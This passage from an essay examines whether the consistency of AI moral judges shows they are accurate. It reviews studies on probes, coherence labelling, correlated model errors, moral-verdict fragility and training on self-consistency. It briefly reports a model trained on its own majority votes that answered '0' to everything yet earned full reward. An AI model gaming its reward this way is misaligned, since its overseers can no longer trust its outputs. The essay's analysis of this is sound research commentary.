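averaged over all the questions. The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises sitting on the fence. Burns and colleagues never gave the probe a correct answer. Over ten sets of questions and five models, it was right 71.2 per cent of the time on average, against 67.2 per cent when they took the models' own answers and corrected for a tendency to favour one option. A probe that learned from correct answers reached 83.7 per cent.

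The formula gives the same score to a probe that labels every statement correctly and one that labels every truth false and every falsehood true, because their answers are equally consistent. Burns and colleagues therefore measured accuracy with the labels as given and with them reversed, and reported the higher figure, though they also suggested a way to tell which reading is right without known answers. Moral beliefs raise the same problem, since Caligula's outlook is as consistent as a decent one.

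In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get a perfect score on the consistency test by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. When the feature is present, the probe assigns 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and when it is absent, the probe does the reverse. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, which is all the test requires. The alternative systems objection therefore applies exactly to this method, because a probe that tracks truth cannot score higher than one that counts letters.

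The proof doesn't establish which feature a probe will find. Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews that a model could classify as positive or negative and added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each at random. The probes' accuracy in classifying the reviews fell to 50 per cent, and many probes detected the added word perfectly. When they instead inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes tracked her opinion. The probes seemed to find whichever feature stood out most in the activations, and sometimes that feature had been the truth.

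### Labels chosen for their coherence

Coherence requires more than the absence of contradiction, so it might do better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that labels claims "true" or "false" by searching for labels that support one another. A set of labels scores well if the model can predict each label from all the others and the labels don't contradict each other. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds or changes one at a time. It repairs any contradiction and usually keeps a change only if the score improves.

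Wen and colleagues then trained models on these labels and compared them with models that had learned from correct answers or from people's labels.

| Task | Source of the comparison labels | Accuracy with those labels | Accuracy with coherent labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions | Correct answers | 92.0 | 90.9 |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | Correct answers | 78.1 | 77.0 |
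| Guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a blog post | Correct answers | 80.5 | 79.7 |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | People's judgments | 65.5 | 68.0 |

Coherent labels did almost as well as correct answers on the first three tasks. On the fourth, they did better than people's labels, but the answers counted as correct were majority votes among four people.

The method failed on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible for it. In each pair of poems, they counted the one that mentioned the sun as better, but did not tell the model. The coherent labels were no better than random guesses, because nothing the model had learned about good poetry linked quality to mentioning the sun.

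Human annotators can be consistent without being accurate. Five people who guessed which blog posts men had written never contradicted themselves, but they were right only 60 per cent of the time on the test posts.

Wen and colleagues illustrate their method with two pairs of opposing claims. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Logic requires only that the claims in each pair get opposite labels, which leaves four ways to label them. One of these ways marks both lying and cheating as more harmless. The method rejects it because the model has learned from its training text that people regard honesty and correct code as more harmless.

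*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why this can work. It defines the coherence of a model's answers as their joint probability under the model. Choosing coherent answers therefore means using the model as a prior, and a model trained on the largest available sample of text is the best prior available in practice. The answers' credibility comes from the text, and coherence helps to bring it out, much as weak foundationalists would expect. This helps with maths, because people correct many mathematical errors before they write their answers down. For morality, a realist has to ask whether the text reflects moral facts or only people's beliefs about them.

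Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a range of such methods under harder conditions. In one test, political statements varied in both accuracy and political leaning. Even when the researchers asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods sorted the statements better by leaning than by accuracy. In another test, the researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with claims about what politics ought to be like. The methods' verdicts were almost as decisive on the political claims as on the maths. Canavan and colleagues think that such claims have no definite answer. A realist may disagree, but would presumably still want an AI judge to be less sure of them than of school arithmetic.

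### Repeated answers and shared mistakes

Many companies treat an answer as reliable if a model keeps giving it. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested this practice with 53 students on a graduate course, who asked three models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions and recorded 50 answers to each question. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct, but the correlations were only between 0.20 and 0.59.

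The most consistent model was not the most accurate. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89 per cent of the time on average, compared with 82 per cent for the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But GPT-4.1's most common answer was right on 48 per cent of the questions, while GPT-4.1-mini's was right on 52 per cent. Even when at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

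Newer models answer far more of these questions correctly, so the error rates are out of date, but the pattern may still hold. In a small follow-up with 48 science questions, Ding found that Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but slightly less accurate, by about two questions.

Some of GPT-4.1-mini's consistency came from favouring certain positions in the list of options, regardless of their content. When Ding shuffled the four options, the model chose the same answer text in every order on only 35 per cent of a sample of science questions.

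Asking a model the same question again also adds little, because every run uses the same weights, the numbers fixed in training. Suppose a model leans towards the correct answer on 60 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions and gives the answer it leans towards 95 per cent of the time. Maya is 30 per cent confident that eating pork is wrong. If one run answers that it is wrong, her confidence should rise to 38 per cent. More runs with the same answer should never raise it above 39 per cent, because they only make her surer which way the model leans. If five independent witnesses, each as reliable as one run, all said that eating pork is wrong, her confidence should rise to 73 per cent.

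Consulting several models helps if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of results, covering 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. If they had picked at random among the three wrong answers, they would have matched 33 per cent of the time. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

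Some of these shared mistakes may come from faulty questions. Ding found some that seemed ambiguous or had the wrong official answer, and good models would tend to "fail" those together. But faulty questions can't easily explain a result from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), where models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, but there was no way to tell from the vote which one.

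Suppose two models each answer 70 per cent of yes-or-no moral questions correctly. If their errors are independent, an answer they share is correct 84 per cent of the time. If they tend to fail on the same questions, so that both are right on 60 per cent and both wrong on 20 per cent, a shared answer is correct only 75 per cent of the time, hardly better than either model alone. In law or science, researchers can look up the answers and measure how far errors overlap. They have no list of correct answers to moral questions, so they can't tell from agreement alone whether AI judges are right or are making the same mistake.

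### How consistent AI judges are about morality

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, ran one of the largest tests of moral consistency. They collected 2,939 personal conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another AI system rewrote each story in 11 ways, and four models from the GPT-4.1 generation decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that the central moral conflict was the same in all of them.

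| What changed | How often the verdict changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 to 13 per cent, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5 per cent |
| The point of view of the story | 24.3 per cent |
| The form of the instructions | 32.4 per cent |

The last row compares instructions that asked for the verdict in different ways, such as before or after an explanation. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a version with no instructions, only 35.7 per cent of the verdicts were the same under all three set-ups.

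If retelling a story from another point of view leaves the right verdict unchanged, at least 12 per cent of the verdicts in that comparison were wrong. But the retellings may not be equivalent, because the way a narrator tells a story can be evidence about how he behaved, and a neutral retelling removes some of that evidence. The changes caused by the form of the instructions are more worrying, because asking a judge to explain its verdict before giving it adds no new information about who was at fault.

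More recent models seem steadier. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without a mode that makes them reason at length before answering. Each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of the ten cases. With so few cases, a true rate of 80 per cent would not be surprising.

The same study tested whether models treat like cases alike, using ten cases, each in three versions that differed only in the demographic details of the people involved. GPT-5.5 changed its verdict in two of the ten cases without extended reasoning and in one with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its verdict in three cases without extended reasoning and in one with it. Supervenience alone does not make these changes mistakes, since the versions do differ, but few people would think the difference matters.

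Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, studied whether models can stick to a stated principle. They told three models to reason as deontologists (who judge acts by rules), utilitarians or virtue ethicists. Each model answered three variants of a scenario from the same standpoint. AI systems and human annotators translated the answers into formal logic and checked each pair for contradictions. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost zero to 78 per cent, depending on the standpoint and scenario. The variants raised slightly different moral tensions, so some contradictions may have come from real differences between the questions. The models were also much smaller than those most people consult.

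A model can give consistent verdicts and still not act on them. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) proposes measuring this gap by asking a model what someone else should do in a situation, then putting the model in the same situation and recording what it does.

None of these figures shows that AI judges are more consistent than people. The 14 per cent reversal rate in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of people looks similar to the rate at which van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models changed their verdicts when nothing else had changed. But the people rated life-and-death dilemmas about a week apart, while the models chose between labels for everyday quarrels and had no memory of their earlier answers.

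A judge may also be consistent because it overlooks morally relevant differences. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes someone who always pays off debts before buying things for themselves. People rated this 2.56 on average, where positive numbers mean morally good behaviour. When the researchers changed a few words so that the person paid off debts before buying food for their children, people's average rating fell to −0.32, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 3.70 to 3.81. A test that counted only changed ratings would have made the model look like the better judge. To distinguish consistency from inattention, a test needs both similar-looking cases that deserve different verdicts and different-looking cases that deserve the same one.

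### Substitutes for moral accuracy

Researchers usually test whether an AI judge is accurate, and not merely consistent, by comparing its verdicts with people's. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that most models' final verdicts closely matched the majority verdict of the study's human annotators. The leading models also agreed with one another in 91 per cent of comparisons, while the annotators agreed with one another in 88 per cent. But models and people relied on different moral grounds, so they could disagree in new cases where those grounds support different verdicts.

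On a realist view, a model could agree perfectly with most people and still be wrong. Suppose the majority is right on 80 per cent of a set of yes-or-no moral questions. A model that copies the majority agrees with it every time and is also right 80 per cent of the time. A better judge, right 90 per cent of the time, can agree with the majority on at most 90 per cent of the questions and perhaps on only 70 per cent. The better judge would therefore score lower on a test of agreement. In a society that accepted slavery, an AI judge would have scored lower on such a test for condemning it.

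Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when one model marked another's answers. The marker gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted mistakes that it shared with them. It gave too little to more accurate models, because it rejected correct answers to questions that it had got wrong. People who mark an AI judge against their own moral opinions have the same problem.

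Agreement with people is still some evidence of accuracy if people's moral judgments have initial credibility. But the judge learned from what people wrote, so its agreement with them is not independent confirmation.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to agree with itself. In test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers a question many times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority, so nobody has to know the right answer. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), this training drives the model towards the answer that was most common at the start. Adding a term that keeps the model trying a variety of answers cannot turn a wrong majority into a right one if the term treats all answers alike. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) likewise proves that under such a reward the model's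 most probable answer becomes certain, whether or not it is correct.

The earlier voting example shows why this can look like success. The judge had a 60 per cent chance of being right on three quarters of the yes-or-no questions and a 40 per cent chance on the rest. Training it to always give its more common answer to each question would raise its overall accuracy from 55 to 75 per cent. But it would then always be wrong on the last quarter, and Maya would no longer see the wavering that had shown those answers were doubtful.

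Such training sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes ruins it. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy can rise at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more hopeful. It investigates when majority votes can replace checked answers, but notes that researchers have not settled when training without correct answers works. In an experiment in *From the Inside Out* (2026), a model trained on its own votes in competition maths came to agree with itself much faster than one trained on correct answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

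*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a small model, after long training on majority votes, answered "0" to science questions regardless of their content. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in water, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. It received full reward because all its answers agreed. Maya did something milder when she reversed two verdicts to fit her principle and then counted them as support for it.

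In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) came closest to testing the realist's inference in ethics. They trained a small Google model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma, compared them in pairs and received a reward for the ones it judged better. The researchers didn't reward consistency directly, but measured it before and after training, along with several signs of good judgment.

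| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 per cent | 6.6 per cent |
| Correct moral chosen for a fable | 56.5 per cent | 53.4 per cent |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3 per cent | 44.0 per cent |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 per cent | 7.5 per cent |

Verdicts that depended on the order of the options became less than half as common, while the other measures stayed about the same or got slightly worse. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to reach a verdict, and that the user's premises were the easiest to reach it from. They made the original model even steadier without training by showing it four carefully chosen examples. Its verdicts then changed with the order of the options only 2.1 per cent of the time, but it accepted the user's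 framing in 29 per cent of cases.

These tests measure good moral judgment only indirectly. Choosing the right moral for a fable tests whether a model understands the story and knows the traditional lesson, and someone could do both while thinking the lesson false. Siding with each party in turn is closer to another kind of inconsistency, because the two verdicts usually conflict. So the experiment doesn't show that the model's moral beliefs became less accurate. It does show that a model can become much more consistent on one test without improving on others, so a buyer who saw only the first row of the table would get the wrong impression.

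### When consistency counts in an AI judge's favour

The realist's best argument starts from the fact that AI judges learn from people. If an AI judge learns the average moral opinion in its training text, it has roughly the same bias as people, but its judgments vary less than any one person's. With a bias of 1 and a variance of 0, its expected error is 1, compared with 5 for Ben. The judge would be about as accurate as the averaged judgment of a hundred people, and Maya would do better to consult it than to consult Ben.

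This argument assumes that the judge is no more biased than people are. The leading models agree closely with human majorities, which gives that assumption some support. But the people who wrote the training text are not a fair sample of humanity, and developers then train their models further, which can add new biases, such as a tendency to side with the user. Even if the argument succeeds, the judge is only about as accurate as the crowd it learned from. Where evolution or culture has misled nearly everyone, the judge will probably make the same mistake, and make it more consistently than Ben does.

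An AI judge's consistency can also be evidence that it is good at judging, if a worse judge would have been less likely to show it. Suppose Maya thinks a judge is equally likely to be good or bad, and that a good judge would pass a certain consistency test 90 per cent of the time and a bad one 60 per cent. If the judge passes, her confidence that it is good should rise from 50 to 60 per cent. If it fails, her confidence should drop to 20 per cent. But if its developers trained it to pass, so that good and bad judges alike would pass 99 per cent of the time, a pass should leave her confidence at 50 per cent. She should therefore prefer tests that the developers didn't train for, and take a failure more seriously than a pass.

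Maya could test the judge for bias directly on cases where she is as sure of the answer as she is of anything, such as whether it is wrong to torture someone for fun. If the judge failed, she shouldn't trust it. But passing would be little evidence that it answers harder questions correctly, since its training text is full of answers to the easy ones. Canavan and colleagues found that methods that learn from easy examples did not reliably work on harder ones, even in subjects with known answers.

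Consistency is most useful when Maya already accepts a principle and needs help applying it. Suppose she asks an AI judge to apply her original principle about meat and animal pain to a thousand meals. The correct answers depend on facts about farms and menus, and she can check a sample of them. If the judge does well on the sample, its consistency on the rest is an advantage over a tired person who judges the same meal differently on Monday and Friday. Maya still has to judge whether the principle itself is true.
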